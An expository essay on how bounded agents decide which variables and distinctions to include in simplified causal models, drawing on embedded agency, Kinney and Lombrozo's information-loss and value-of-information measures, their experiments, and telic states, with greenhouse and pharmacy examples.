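# How bounded agents choose which parts of the world to model, and how this changes with capability

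## Agents, causal models and the need to leave things out

An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a football team, a chess program or a bacterium swimming towards sugar. To choose well, it needs to predict the effects of its actions. Nearly every agent is far smaller than the world it acts in, so it predicts using a simplified model that leaves out most of that world's causes, effects and distinctions. A bounded agent has too little data, memory, computation or time to represent and reason about everything in its world. Decision theorists, psychologists, philosophers of science and machine-learning researchers have studied how such agents choose what to include in their models.

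A greenhouse keeper who wants healthy plants decides each morning whether to water a bench of tomato seedlings. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use a similar case, a Mr Jones with a lawn sprinkler, to explain what makes someone an agent. Mr Jones can water or not, the watering affects how green the grass is, and he waters because it makes the grass green. The last condition matters most. If somebody swapped the seedlings for cacti, the keeper would soon water less, whereas a timer on the tap would carry on as before.

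A causal model represents such a case with variables and arrows. The variables are quantities or conditions that can take different values (sunny or dull, litres of water, healthy or wilting), and the arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Equations or probabilities specify how the value of each effect depends on the values of its causes. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. Water is a direct cause of the plants' health in a model with only those two variables, but an indirect cause if the model adds soil moisture between them.

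Arrows are useful for predicting what an intervention would do. To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving the other mechanisms alone. In the diagram, this means deleting the arrows that point into the variable. Suppose that half of all days are sunny, and that the keeper waters on 80% of sunny days but only 20% of dull ones. On sunny days, 30% of the plants wilt with water and 80% without; on dull days, the figures are 5% and 10%. If the keeper watered every day, 17.5% of plants would wilt, compared with 45% if the keeper never watered. Someone who read only the keeper's diary would find 25% of plants wilting on watered days and 24% on unwatered days, and might conclude that watering does nothing. The diary figures are so close because the keeper waters mostly on sunny days, when plants are more likely to wilt.

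The keeper does not need to have such a diagram in mind. A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict the results of its actions, and it can be implicit in the agent's behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that, for very general agents, the policy (the rule that takes the agent from situations to actions) contains all the information needed to simulate the environment. A keeper who waters whenever the top inch of soil feels dry has only a partial model, which makes predictions for some situations, actions or features and not others. This keeper's model covers lack of water but not greenfly.

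### Dropping a variable and merging its values

An agent can shrink a causal model by dropping a variable or by coarse-graining it, which means merging several of its values into one, as when shades of red become "red". Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, illustrate both with a parent's model of a toddler's tantrums. The model may include the time of day or omit it, and it may record how many minutes the toddler napped or only whether there was a nap. They treat both operations as compression and measure what each one loses on the same scale.

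The greenhouse looks like this at three levels of detail:

| Level | Variables and their values | Arrows | A choice it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Sun (hours), water (litres), vent (degrees open), soil moisture (%), root condition, number of wilting leaves | Sun → water; sun, water and vent → soil moisture → roots → leaves; sun → leaves | Whether to give 3 litres or 4 with the vent half open |
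| Middle | Sun (sunny, dull), water (none, light, heavy), plants (healthy, wilting) | Sun → water; sun → plants; water → plants | Whether a dull day calls for a light watering |
| Coarse | Water (yes, no), plants (healthy, wilting) | Water → plants | Whether watering beats not watering, on the usual mix of days |

The middle-level model leaves out the soil, the roots and the vent, which the fine-level model includes. As *Do Not Marginalize Mechanisms, Rather Consolidate!* (2023) explains, when a model drops a variable, whatever that variable affected must now depend on the variable's own causes. In the fine-level model, water affects the plants through the soil, so the middle-level model needs an arrow directly from water to the plants.

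*Causal Models*, a chapter of the social science textbook Integrated Inferences, gives a working rule for which omissions are safe. A modeller may leave out intermediate steps and any outside factor that affects only one of the remaining variables, but must keep a common cause of two remaining variables. War raises both deaths and prices, so anyone who drops war from the model has to account for the link between the two in some other way. In the greenhouse, the sun is a common cause because it affects both the keeper's habits and the plants. The coarse model omits the sun, which is why the diary showed 25% against 24%. A keeper can still use the coarse model, but has to learn the strength of its one arrow from trials, such as watering on days picked by coin toss, and not from the diary.

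Even when a variable can safely be left out, the model still depends on an assumption about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a gas grill model with variables for the gas, the igniter and the flame but none for oxygen. Its equations hold only while there is enough oxygen in the air. Similarly, none of the three greenhouse models has a variable for the roof, so all of them fail after a hailstorm damages it.

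Merging values of a variable X means replacing X with some function of it, f(X). The post *how to throw away information in causal dags* states that this loses no information for predicting another variable Y exactly when P(Y | f(X)) = P(Y | X), that is, when the merged value gives the same probabilities for Y as the original. If Y is the health of seedlings, merging tap water with rain-barrel water may pass this test. Merging light with heavy watering fails it if 2 litres keep the seedlings healthy and 10 litres rot the roots, and "water the plants" is then an ambiguous instruction.

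Xia and Bareinboim (2025) illustrate this ambiguity with a numerical example in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one cheap insurance plan and 10% under another, and an analyst merges the two plans into a single value, "cheap". The effect of a cheap plan on the chance of approval then depends on which plan a customer actually gets. Of the cheap plans sold by the more reputable of two companies, four in five are the one with the 90% success rate, and at the other company the proportion is reversed. The approval rate for "cheap" is therefore 74% at the first company and 26% at the second. Xia and Bareinboim make the coarse model consistent again by treating an intervention on the merged value as a draw from the mix of values behind it. Because the result depends on that mix, a category can work well for years and then fail when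 the mix changes, even if the underlying causal laws stay the same.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) adds a third operation, joining several variables into one that keeps every combination of their values. It proves that joining variables, dropping variables and merging values are enough to produce any simplification that maps groups of detailed variables onto coarser ones. Of the three, only dropping variables and merging values lose information.

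### Why an agent cannot hold all of its world

An agent with unlimited computation would not need to choose which parts of the world to model. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described such an idealised agent, called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives each a probability, updates the probabilities as observations come in, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It may be uncertain which environment it is in, but it knows what each hypothesis implies about how the environment would respond to its actions.

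*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI with Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the screen, presses the buttons and holds the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He is not in the game, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy, by contrast, is playing real life. She is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she acts on. She is therefore smaller than that world and cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it. AIXI could not be an embedded agent like Emmy, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is itself uncomputable, so none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI.

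A huge world may obey very short laws, but an agent also needs to know the world's state to make predictions. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent built out of such cells might well store that rule, but it could not store the state of the grid. Predicting one cell's colour a step ahead requires knowing the present colours of 9 cells. Two steps require 25 cells and a hundred steps require 40,401, because the relevant patch grows by one cell on every side with each step. Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that the size of an embedded agent's internal state limits its capacity, so that some patterns of behaviour are always beyond it.

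Besides being very large, a complete model of the world would have to include the agent in full detail, so the self-model alone would be as big as the agent that holds it. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". Predictions can also defeat themselves. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the future route of a road while the builders, who can see the map, deliberately build the road somewhere else. The keeper faces a mild version of this problem every morning, when the forecast that the seedlings will wilt prompts the keeper to water them, which prevents the wilting.

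So the embedded agent's hypotheses don't include the truth. The standard theory of learning still guarantees that an agent that updates by Bayes' rule will predict nearly as well as the best of the wrong models it started with. But it no longer guarantees that the agent's probabilities will ever stop swinging back and forth, or that the agent will ever identify the right causal structure.

Researchers disagree about how much smaller agents are than their environments, and whether this gap will last. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis", which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes, holds that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". The same work contrasts this with Huh and colleagues' platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that AI models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. The two hypotheses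 don't seem to me directly opposed, since models could all converge on a representation that still omits most of the world.

### Four limits, and the difference between capacity and capability

An agent can be limited by data, memory, computation or time, and relieving one limit may not relieve another. Data often run out first. A yes-or-no outcome with a single yes-or-no cause can respond in 4 ways (always, never, only with the cause, only without it). With two causes there are 16 possible patterns, and with n causes there are 2^(2^n), which for five causes is over four billion. One summer's records can't distinguish among that many. Memory is a separate limit. A greenhouse keeper who knew the right action for every combination of ten variables with five values each would have to store 9,765,625 entries. Computation is needed to get from a model to a choice. Even a keeper with a perfect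 model has about a billion possible schedules when deciding whether to water on each day of a month. Time can run out even when the other resources are sufficient, for example when the sun is already heating the greenhouse and the keeper has to act at once.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) starts from people's limited time, computation and communication, and notes that having less time makes limited computation more restrictive. A human lifetime also limits data to well under a million hours of experience. Machines don't necessarily have these limits. GPT-3, an older language model, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. One machine can also directly copy what another has learned.

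Agents can also trade one resource for another. A computer can solve any scrambled Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their method fits in a short booklet.

An agent's capacity is the memory, computation and data it can use for modelling. Its capability is how well it achieves goals, across how many goals and over how long a horizon. One common measure of capability is regret, the gap between an agent's performance and the best possible. Under the keeper's old habit 24.5% of plants wilted overall, against 17.5% with daily watering, so the habit's regret was 7 percentage points. A bigger notebook would not have closed that gap, but tossing a coin for a few mornings to decide whether to water might have.

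Experiments on neural networks show the same separation between how much an agent can represent and how much it does with that capacity. Lewandowski and colleagues trained networks to keep producing behaviour that a predictor could predict only by continuing to learn. Deep linear networks managed this, and did much better with more layers and slightly better with wider ones. Deep networks with a common nonlinear design collapsed, even though they can represent far more functions. The task was artificial and each agent observed only its own actions, so the results are weak evidence about which design is better in general.

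An agent that can't model its whole world needs some way to select which parts to include. Its goals are an obvious basis for selection, since information is valuable to an agent only if it could change a choice. Its limits must also matter. Selection is difficult because judging something irrelevant seems to require thinking about it, a problem close to what philosophers call the frame problem. It is also unclear whether agents include more of the world as they become more capable. An agent tracks a consequence when it represents a possible effect of an action and takes that effect into account in its choice. A far more capable gardener might track how watering affects the neighbour's well and the river beyond it, or might simply grow better tomatoes. Greater capacity could also change how much detail an agent models. It is unclear whether an agent with memory and computation to spare would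 still have any reason to treat 3 litres and 4 litres alike, as "a light watering".

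## How goals decide which distinctions matter

In the greenhouse figures given earlier, watering saves plants on both sunny and dull days, so a keeper who wants healthy plants should water every day and can leave the sun out of the model without making worse choices. If the keeper's goal were instead to forecast how many plants will wilt, the model would have to include the sun, because far more watered plants wilt on sunny days than on dull ones.

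Kinney and Lombrozo have built a theory on this idea. They separately measure how much information about an effect a model loses when simplified and how much worse an agent's decisions become.

### How much information a simpler model loses

The measure of information adapts one that Claude Shannon published in 1948. For a cause C and an effect E, the causal mutual information is

CMI(C, E) = Σ q(c) · p(e | do(c)) · log₂ [ p(e | do(c)) / p(e) ]

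with the sum running over every value c of the cause and e of the effect. Here do(c) is an intervention that sets the cause to c, q(c) is how often that setting comes up, and p(e) is the overall probability of e across all the settings. The formula gives the average number of bits that a person learns about the effect from hearing how the cause was set. One bit is what the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides. If no setting of the cause changes the chances of the effect, the answer is zero.

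When a simpler version Ĉ replaces C, the information lost is the difference:

L(C, Ĉ, E) = CMI(C, E) − CMI(Ĉ, E)

In the greenhouse example, the four combinations of sunny or dull days with watered or unwatered plants are equally common. Sun and watering together give about 0.31 bits of information about whether a plant wilts, while watering alone gives about 0.07. Leaving out the sun therefore loses 0.24 bits, nearly four fifths of the total, but this loss doesn't matter to a keeper who wants healthy plants.

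The loss depends on q as well as on the causal laws. Suppose three settings of a cause produce an effect 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, and a modeller merges the 10% and 50% settings. If all three settings are equally common, merging loses about 0.10 bits. If the two merged settings are equally common but together make up only a fifth of cases, it loses about 0.03 bits. Dropping a distinction that rarely comes up therefore loses little on average, even if the distinction matters a great deal when it comes up.

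### The right grain for a cause, and the background

Philosophers of causation, especially James Woodward, had already identified two features that make some true causal claims better than others. One is proportionality, which concerns how finely a claim divides up the cause. In Stephen Yablo's standard example from 1992, a pigeon pecks at every red target and nothing else. "Red targets make it peck" covers every target the pigeon pecks at. "Scarlet targets make it peck" is also true, but it is too narrow because the pigeon pecks at crimson targets too.

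Suppose that scarlet targets, other red targets and targets of other colours are equally common, and that the pigeon pecks at all red targets. A variable that distinguishes all three kinds of target carries 0.92 bits about whether the pigeon pecks. A variable with only the values red and not red carries the same amount, so merging the reds loses no information about pecking. If the pigeon is retrained to peck only at scarlet, the three-valued variable still carries 0.92 bits, but the two-valued one carries 0.25, so the same merger now loses about two thirds of a bit.

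Yablo, and Woodward in earlier work, held that "red" was the more proportional cause of the first pigeon's pecking. Woodward later treated the two variables as equally proportional, since knowing either one is enough to predict when the bird will peck. Kinney and Lombrozo follow the later Woodward, and prefer "red" because it is the more compressed of two equally informative choices. That preference doesn't settle cases where merging values loses information. As the blog post *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* points out, the proportionality criterion counts against any such compression, and Woodward says far less about causes that only change probabilities, as most causes outside pigeon experiments do. Kinney and Lombrozo treat proportionality as a matter of degree, so a cause is more proportional the less information it loses compared with finer alternatives.

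A causal claim is stable if it holds across a wide range of background conditions that it doesn't mention. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is stable because it holds across many diets, jobs and climates. Woodward contrasts this with a gene that typically leads to dyslexia. The gene stops children learning to read if schools do nothing about early reading failure, but it has much less effect if schools treat dyslexia. The claim "this gene stops children reading" is therefore unstable, because it depends on how schools respond. On Kinney and Lombrozo's measure, the link from a cause C to an effect E is stable against a background condition B when dropping B loses little information about E, so that L({C, B}, {C}, E) is small.

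Philosophers had discussed proportionality and stability separately, but the same formula covers both because dropping a variable is a kind of merging. For example, someone who stops recording whether the school treats dyslexia has merged "gene, treated" with "gene, untreated".

The formula is partly a matter of choice. In *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, a 2022 conference paper, Kinney and Lombrozo used a different formula, which gave losses of 0.03 and 0.31 bits in two of their test cases. The later formula gives 0.01 and 0.06 bits for the same cases. Both formulas rank the cases in the same order, and Kinney and Lombrozo base only qualitative predictions on the formulas.

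### What the lost information is worth

The value of information is an older idea from decision theory, which Kinney and Lombrozo credit to David Blackwell and I. J. Good. An agent can take various actions a, and its utility u(a, e) depends on the action and on the effect. The expected utility of an action is the average of u(a, e), weighted by the probability of each effect if the agent takes that action. Before acting, the agent may be able to observe some variables O. Their value is

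VOI(O) = Σ p(o) · max E(u | a; o) − max E(u | a)

where each "max" picks the best available action. The first term is what the agent can expect if it sees O and then chooses, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses blind. The value of lost information compares detailed observations O with a simplified version Ô:

VOLI(O, Ô) = VOI(O) − VOI(Ô)

The blind-choice term is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves the drop in the expected utility of the agent's best choice. This drop is never negative because, by a theorem, free information can't hurt an agent that chooses by expected utility.

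Kinney and Lombrozo give the example of a pharmacist deciding which headache medicines to stock. Two invented ingredients, Reptol and Psylo, each come in two types. Type-1 Reptol helps 98% of patients, Type-2 Reptol helps 70%, and both types of Psylo help 1%. A simpler model merges the types and records only "Reptol" or "Psylo". If the four medicines are equally common, the full model carries about 0.69 bits of information about whether a patient improves and the simpler model carries about 0.63, so merging the types loses about 0.06 bits.

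Whether merging the types matters depends on the manager's instructions. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the manager wants every medicine that helps at least 50% of patients, both types of Reptol pass and both types of Psylo fail, so the merged model is good enough. If the manager asks for at least 80%, only Type-1 Reptol passes. A pharmacist who knows only "Reptol" has to treat both types alike and will be wrong about one of them.

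| Manager's threshold | Right decisions, choosing blind | Right decisions, merged model | Right decisions, full model | Value of lost information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 in 4 | 4 in 4 | 4 in 4 | 0 |
| 80% | 3 in 4 | 3 in 4 | 4 in 4 | 0.25 |

At the 80% threshold, the merged model is useless because the pharmacist could do equally well by refusing every medicine without looking at it. The model is also misleading, since "Reptol" helps 84% of patients on average and so appears to pass.

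The number of bits lost is a poor guide to how much worse decisions become. If Type-1 Reptol helped 85% of patients instead of 98%, merging the types would lose only 0.01 bits, but one decision in four would still be wrong at the 80% threshold. In the greenhouse, leaving out the sun loses 0.24 bits but makes no decision worse.

A change in what the keeper wants can make it useful again to know whether a day is sunny. Suppose a drought makes water so expensive that a day's watering costs the keeper as much as losing 7 plants in every 100. Watering saves 50 plants in 100 on a sunny day and 5 on a dull one, so it is now worth doing only on sunny days. A keeper who can tell the days apart loses the equivalent of 23.5 plants in 100 on average, while one who can't waters every day and loses 24.5. The distinction has become worth one plant in 100, although sun and water affect the plants just as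 they did before.

### Drawing categories from preferences

If utilities can show which distinctions don't matter, a program could use them to draw the categories. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) proposes such a program as a correction to causal feature learning, a method that Chalupka, Perona, Eberhardt and others developed. The original method doesn't use goals. It merges two values of a cause if each effect is as probable under one as under the other, and merges two values of an effect if they are equally probable under every cause.

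Kinney and Watson use invented figures to show how the method can draw both too many distinctions and too few. Among Marlboro smokers, 2.6% die before 50 and 2.6% live past 90. Both figures are 2.4% for smokers of other brands and 0.1% for non-smokers. Because 2.6% differs from 2.4%, the method doesn't merge the brands into "smoker". It does merge death before 50 and death after 90 into a single outcome, because the two figures are equal within each group.

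The proposed replacement, pragmatic causal feature learning, merges two outcomes only if the agent values them equally whatever the cause. It merges two values of a cause if both are best for the agent or neither is. In the smoking example, the expected utility is about 1,947 for not smoking, 1,772 for smoking Marlboro and 1,729 for smoking another brand. The method therefore merges the brands, since neither is the best choice, but keeps early and late death separate.

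The rule for causes reduces any number of options to two categories, "best" and "not best". That is enough for an agent that can always take the best option. But a smoker who can't quit would still want to know that one brand scores 43 points above the rest, and the merged variable no longer contains that information. The working version of the program can keep more distinctions, because it groups options with similar expected utilities.

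Kinney and Watson also ran both methods on 13,140 weekly records of winds and sea temperatures in the equatorial Pacific. The older method found four wind patterns, each with a different effect on temperature, including those behind El Niño and La Niña. For their own method, they invented an agent that strongly prefers temperatures near 26°C. This method picked out one pattern, an extreme form of the westerly winds that bring El Niño, and grouped the rest together.

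The agent's preference for 26°C determined which temperatures counted as different, but the program needed the records to find which winds produced them. Nobody could have deduced from that preference alone that westerly winds are the ones to watch. This result supports an answer to the objection, which Kinney and Watson acknowledge, that such a program only repeats what the agent cares about and discovers nothing about the Pacific. They make the broader reply that discovery is always directed at some goal.

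### Whether people simplify in this way

Kinney and Lombrozo tested their theory in six online experiments with 2,364 participants. In Experiment 1, 450 people read lab results about an invented mushroom, insect or rock. In one version, insect larvae grew in tanks that were warm or cold and humid or dry. 1% of larvae in cold tanks developed blue wings, compared with 70% in warm, dry tanks. The figure for warm, humid tanks was 70%, 85% or 98%, depending on the participant's group. Participants then rated how good it would be to include certain claims in a summary, on a scale from −3 to 3. The compressed claim was that a warm tank causes blue wings, and the most favourable detailed claim was that a warm, humid tank does.

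Experiment 2 repeated this with 483 people, who rated the compressed claim before seeing the detailed ones, and the 70% figure fell to 55%. In both experiments, the more information the compressed claim lost, the fewer people preferred it.

| Experiment | Blue wings in warm tanks (humid, dry) | Information lost (bits) | Share who strictly preferred the compressed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70%, 70% | 0 | 36% |
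| 1 | 85%, 70% | 0.01 | 21% |
| 1 | 98%, 70% | 0.06 | 10% |
| 2 | 55%, 55% | 0 | 39% |
| 2 | 85%, 55% | 0.04 | 10% |
| 2 | 98%, 55% | 0.11 | 2% |

The trend matches the theory's prediction, but the results in the top row of each experiment are less impressive. When humidity made no difference, participants rated the compressed claim higher on average, but well over half rated the detailed claim at least as high. People seem to have a real but fairly mild preference for compression.

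Lien and Cheng's rival explanation, proposed in 2000, is that people favour the cause with the greatest contrast, meaning the probability of the effect with the cause minus its probability without it. In the first two experiments, contrast and information loss made the same predictions. Experiment 3 (458 people) separated them with three sets of results for tanks in four temperature bands, from extremely cold to extremely warm. The rates of blue wings across the bands were 1%, 70%, 70% and 1% in the first set, 1%, 70%, 98% and 1% in the second, and 43%, 70%, 70% and 43% in the third. Merging the middle bands loses information only in the second set, whereas contrast theory predicts similar preferences for the second and third sets. Participants preferred the detailed claim in the second set and the merged claim in the other two, to much the same degree in both. This is good evidence for information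 loss over contrast.

Experiment 4 added goals to the medicine story and to a parallel story about training programmes for employees. Everyone saw figures like those for Reptol and Psylo, but the threshold was 50% for some and 80% for others. At 50%, where the lost information had no value, participants rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as "Type-1 Reptol reduces headaches", however many bits the shorter claim lost. At 80% they preferred the detailed claim, and more strongly when the shorter claim lost more information. The evidence about headaches was the same for both thresholds, so the difference must come from the decision. It arose mostly because participants rated the shorter claim higher when the detail was useless, not because they rated the detailed claim lower.

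The weak point of Experiment 4 is its selection of participants. Kinney and Lombrozo kept 372 people and excluded 408 who failed comprehension checks, plus 26 because of a software bug. The checks asked which medicines the participant would stock and what rule those decisions followed, so the people who remained had already worked out whether the type of Reptol mattered. Kinney and Lombrozo found broadly similar patterns when they repeated the main analyses with everyone included. Experiment 5 is more reassuring because it dropped the questions about the rule and lost only 20 people, keeping 400.

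Those 400 participants described in their own words what they had learned. More of them wrote that Reptol works whichever type it is when the type was irrelevant to the decision, and more distinguished the types when it was relevant. The number of bits lost made no detectable difference this time. Two coders classified the answers and agreed outright on about 70% of them, so the categories were somewhat fuzzy.

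Ratings of a summary might reflect good manners in conversation more than how people think, since considerate speakers leave out irrelevant detail anyway. Experiment 6 therefore had 202 people play a game in which they bought a note card for their own later use. One card said only that mushrooms were stronger remedies than flowers, and the other ranked all five remedies. When the cards cost the same, a large majority bought the full ranking. When the full ranking cost 20 gold coins more, people were more likely to buy it if the remedies differed widely in strength. Kinney and Lombrozo report in their supplement that a second version of the game reproduced the effect of price but not the effect of differences in strength.

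The evidence that goals affect how detailed people's causal claims are is fairly strong, at least for American internet users and for problems that take a few minutes. It is weaker on whether people weigh lost information by degrees or only consider whether it matters. In a contrary finding, Bechlivanidis and colleagues reported in 2017 that people prefer concrete explanations to abstract ones even when the extra detail doesn't help predict anything. Kinney and Lombrozo answer that those participants were explaining single events, which is a different task from describing a general pattern. This seems right, but it narrows what the theory covers.

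If goals affect how specific a claim is, a listener can also infer the speaker's goals from its specificity. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, compare the claim that living among many families with children increases bicycle purchases with the claim that living in an affluent neighbourhood of such families does. Somebody who adds "affluent" may be reporting a pattern in the sales figures, or may be showing how much wealth matters to them when they think about other people.

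### When the goal comes before the states

In Kinney and Lombrozo's theory, the agent has a detailed set of variables available, and its goal determines which of them it can merge. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) make a stronger claim in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, arguing that there is no detailed set of states until a goal creates one. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards, a designer usually specifies the possible states of the world first and then attaches rewards to them. Amir and his colleagues argue that living creatures have no such ready-made list. They draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that various objects count as "cups" because they all serve a thirsty person's purpose, not because they were already similar.

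*States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) formalizes how goals decide which distinctions matter. An experience is a sequence of observations and actions. An agent usually can't be sure which experience it will have, so it compares probability distributions over experiences. A goal g is a preference ordering of those distributions. Two distributions A and B are equivalent for that goal, written A ~g B, if each is at least as good as the other. The goal thereby sorts all distributions into classes of equally good ones. Each class is a telic state, from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose.

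Suppose someone wants to walk to the park. All routes that get there are equally good, so they form a single telic state. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, that state splits into routes that pass the café and routes that don't, even though the streets are the same.

Sorting into classes works only if, whenever A is equivalent to B and B to C, A is also equivalent to C. Human preferences sometimes break this rule, and Amir, Niv and Langdon attribute this to chance variation in the samples of experience that people judge from. The rule can also fail in *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024), where an agent can't tell two chances of success apart if they differ by no more than some small amount. If that amount is 10 percentage points, 50% is equivalent to 58% and 58% to 66%, but 50% is not equivalent to 66%. The paper's worked example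 avoids the problem by using fixed cut-offs, but two nearly identical policies then count as different states if they fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

The evidence from animals is thin. Amir, Niv and Langdon reanalysed an experiment in which rats smelled an odour and then poked their noses into a left or right well for sugar water. The wells differed in how much sugar water they gave or how soon they gave it, and which well was better changed from time to time. The researchers assumed that each rat's goal was a weighted mix of larger amounts, shorter delays and pokes to the right, and found the weights that best matched its behaviour. The weights for amount and delay were significantly higher than for simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight for pokes to the right was not. However, the method in effect assumes that each rat wanted whatever it got more of. This is a sensible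 way to guess a goal, but it doesn't test whether rats divide their experience into telic states.

The stronger view also assumes more than it appears to. Amir, Niv and Langdon acknowledge assuming a fixed set of possible observations and actions. In the rat study, this set already separates a left odour from a right one and a long delay from a short one. They suggest that goals may shape perception and movement too, but they have not derived these basic distinctions from goals. The 2025 account by Amir and colleagues also assumes that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which is needed to work out which experiences a policy is likely to bring. The walker may treat all routes to the park as equally good, but still has to know where each one turns left. Telic states describe well which results are worth telling apart, but an agent needs further distinctions to bring those results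 about, and these depend on its environment as well as its goal.

### An agent that wants only to predict

Scientists often say they want to describe the world as it is, regardless of what anyone wants from it. An agent whose only goal is accurate prediction looks like a counterexample to the claim that goals decide which distinctions matter, because it seems to have no practical interest that could make a true distinction irrelevant.

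Kinney and Lombrozo can treat this agent exactly. Suppose it announces a probability a(e) for each value of the effect and receives utility log₂[a(e)/p(e)]. Its utility is higher when it gave a high probability to the value that occurs, and higher still if that value was unlikely beforehand. If the agent sees how the cause was set, it does best to announce the true probabilities p(e | do(c)), and its expected score is the causal mutual information, CMI(C, E). Without that information, it does best to announce p(e) and scores zero. For the predictor, the value of information therefore equals the amount of information, and the value of lost information equals L. Merging the two types of Reptol lowers its expected score by 0.06, whatever threshold the manager sets.

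Even this agent can ignore some details. It can merge scarlet with crimson if the pigeon pecks at both, and it can ignore the colour of the flowerpots when it forecasts wilting. Its goal still helps decide which distinctions matter, because somebody has to choose which effect it predicts.

Which distinctions matter also depends on how forecasts are scored, so "accurate prediction" covers several goals. Suppose a forecaster only has to say whether a medicine will help each patient, and scores 1 for each correct answer. With the full model, the best forecasts are "yes" for both types of Reptol and "no" for Psylo, which are right 91.5% of the time. The best forecasts are the same with the merged model, so merging doesn't lower this forecaster's score.

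Amir and colleagues treat prediction as another goal with its own states. A physicist describes a pendulum by its angle and angular velocity because those are the fewest numbers needed to predict and control it. On this view, a supposedly neutral description is one that serves the goals of prediction and control. That may well be true, but it makes the stronger view hard to refute, because almost any description would serve some goal one could name. A fair test has to specify the goal independently of the description, then change the goal while keeping the evidence the same, as Kinney and Lombrozo did with the pharmacist's threshold.

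### An agent whose goals may change

A pharmacist with a 50% threshold loses nothing by forgetting which type of Reptol is which. If the manager later raises the threshold to 80%, the forgotten distinction becomes worth 0.25 per medicine. Kinney and Lombrozo suspect that people care somewhat about information with no present use because they may be unsure of their values or expect them to change.

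Their formula can be extended to such an agent. If the agent must choose a model now but will learn its goal before it acts, the expected loss from a simplification is the average value of the lost information across the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. With one chance in five that the threshold will rise to 80%, merging the types loses 0.05 per medicine on average. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, it would fall between 70% and 98% in 28% of cases, and the expected loss would be 0.07. If Type-1 Reptol also helped only 85% of patients, the expected loss would be just under 0.04.

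The information lost by merging two things deserves some attention even when no current decision depends on it, because the more their effects differ, the more possible goals would make the merger a mistake. If two things have exactly the same effect on the outcome in question, distinguishing them is useless for any goal that concerns only that outcome. An agent that might end up with any goal at all would therefore have to keep nearly everything that the predictor keeps. Few agents are in that position, but deciding what to keep still requires a list of possible goals with probabilities, which is hard to draw up because people often come to want things they didn't expect.

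In the telic view, an agent adapts to a new goal by changing which states it distinguishes. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin simulated an agent on a line whose goal was to finish near one point and away from another. The agent could change its behaviour only by a limited amount at a time. When they moved the desired point further away, the agent could no longer reach the old success state, and their algorithm split off an intermediate state that the agent could reach first.

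An agent can redraw its states only if it has information that the current states leave out. A walker who has grouped all "ways to the park" into one state and starts to want coffee can split that state in two only if she knows which streets have a café, which the state itself doesn't record. Kinney and Lombrozo assume that people hold a fragmentary, revisable picture of how the world works and build a sharper model from it when a question comes up. If so, the current goal can decide which distinctions go into the model while the agent keeps others in reserve. A walker who remembers only that the routes reach the park will have to go out and look for a café.

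## Choosing a model when capacity is limited

A walker who wants to remember where the cafés are, in case she ever wants coffee, has to learn their locations and store them. Both use capacity, so a distinction can be useful but not worth the capacity it takes.

Suppose a greenhouse keeper could learn five facts before deciding what to do. Knowing how moist the soil is would raise the expected utility of the keeper's best choice by 0.25, knowing the weather forecast by 0.10, knowing which benches are draughty by 0.03, knowing the brand of compost by 0.001, and knowing the colour of the pots by 0. The facts are independent, meaning that each adds the same amount whichever others the keeper knows. Learning and remembering a fact takes effort, which lowers utility by the same amount for each fact. The keeper does best to learn and remember every fact that adds more utility than the effort takes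 away.

| Price per fact | Facts kept | Value of those facts | Total price | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 0.0005 | 4 | 0.381 | 0.002 | 0.379 |
| 0 | 4 or 5 | 0.381 | 0 | 0.381 |

At a price of zero, the keeper has no reason to learn the colour of the pots and no reason to avoid learning it.

The number of facts the keeper remembers changes only when the penalty per fact passes the value of one of them. The keeper holds three facts at any penalty between 0.001 and 0.03, so the penalty could fall almost thirtyfold without changing the model. A fixed limit works much like a penalty. A keeper with room for two facts keeps the soil and the forecast and loses 0.031 in value, while one with room for three loses 0.001.

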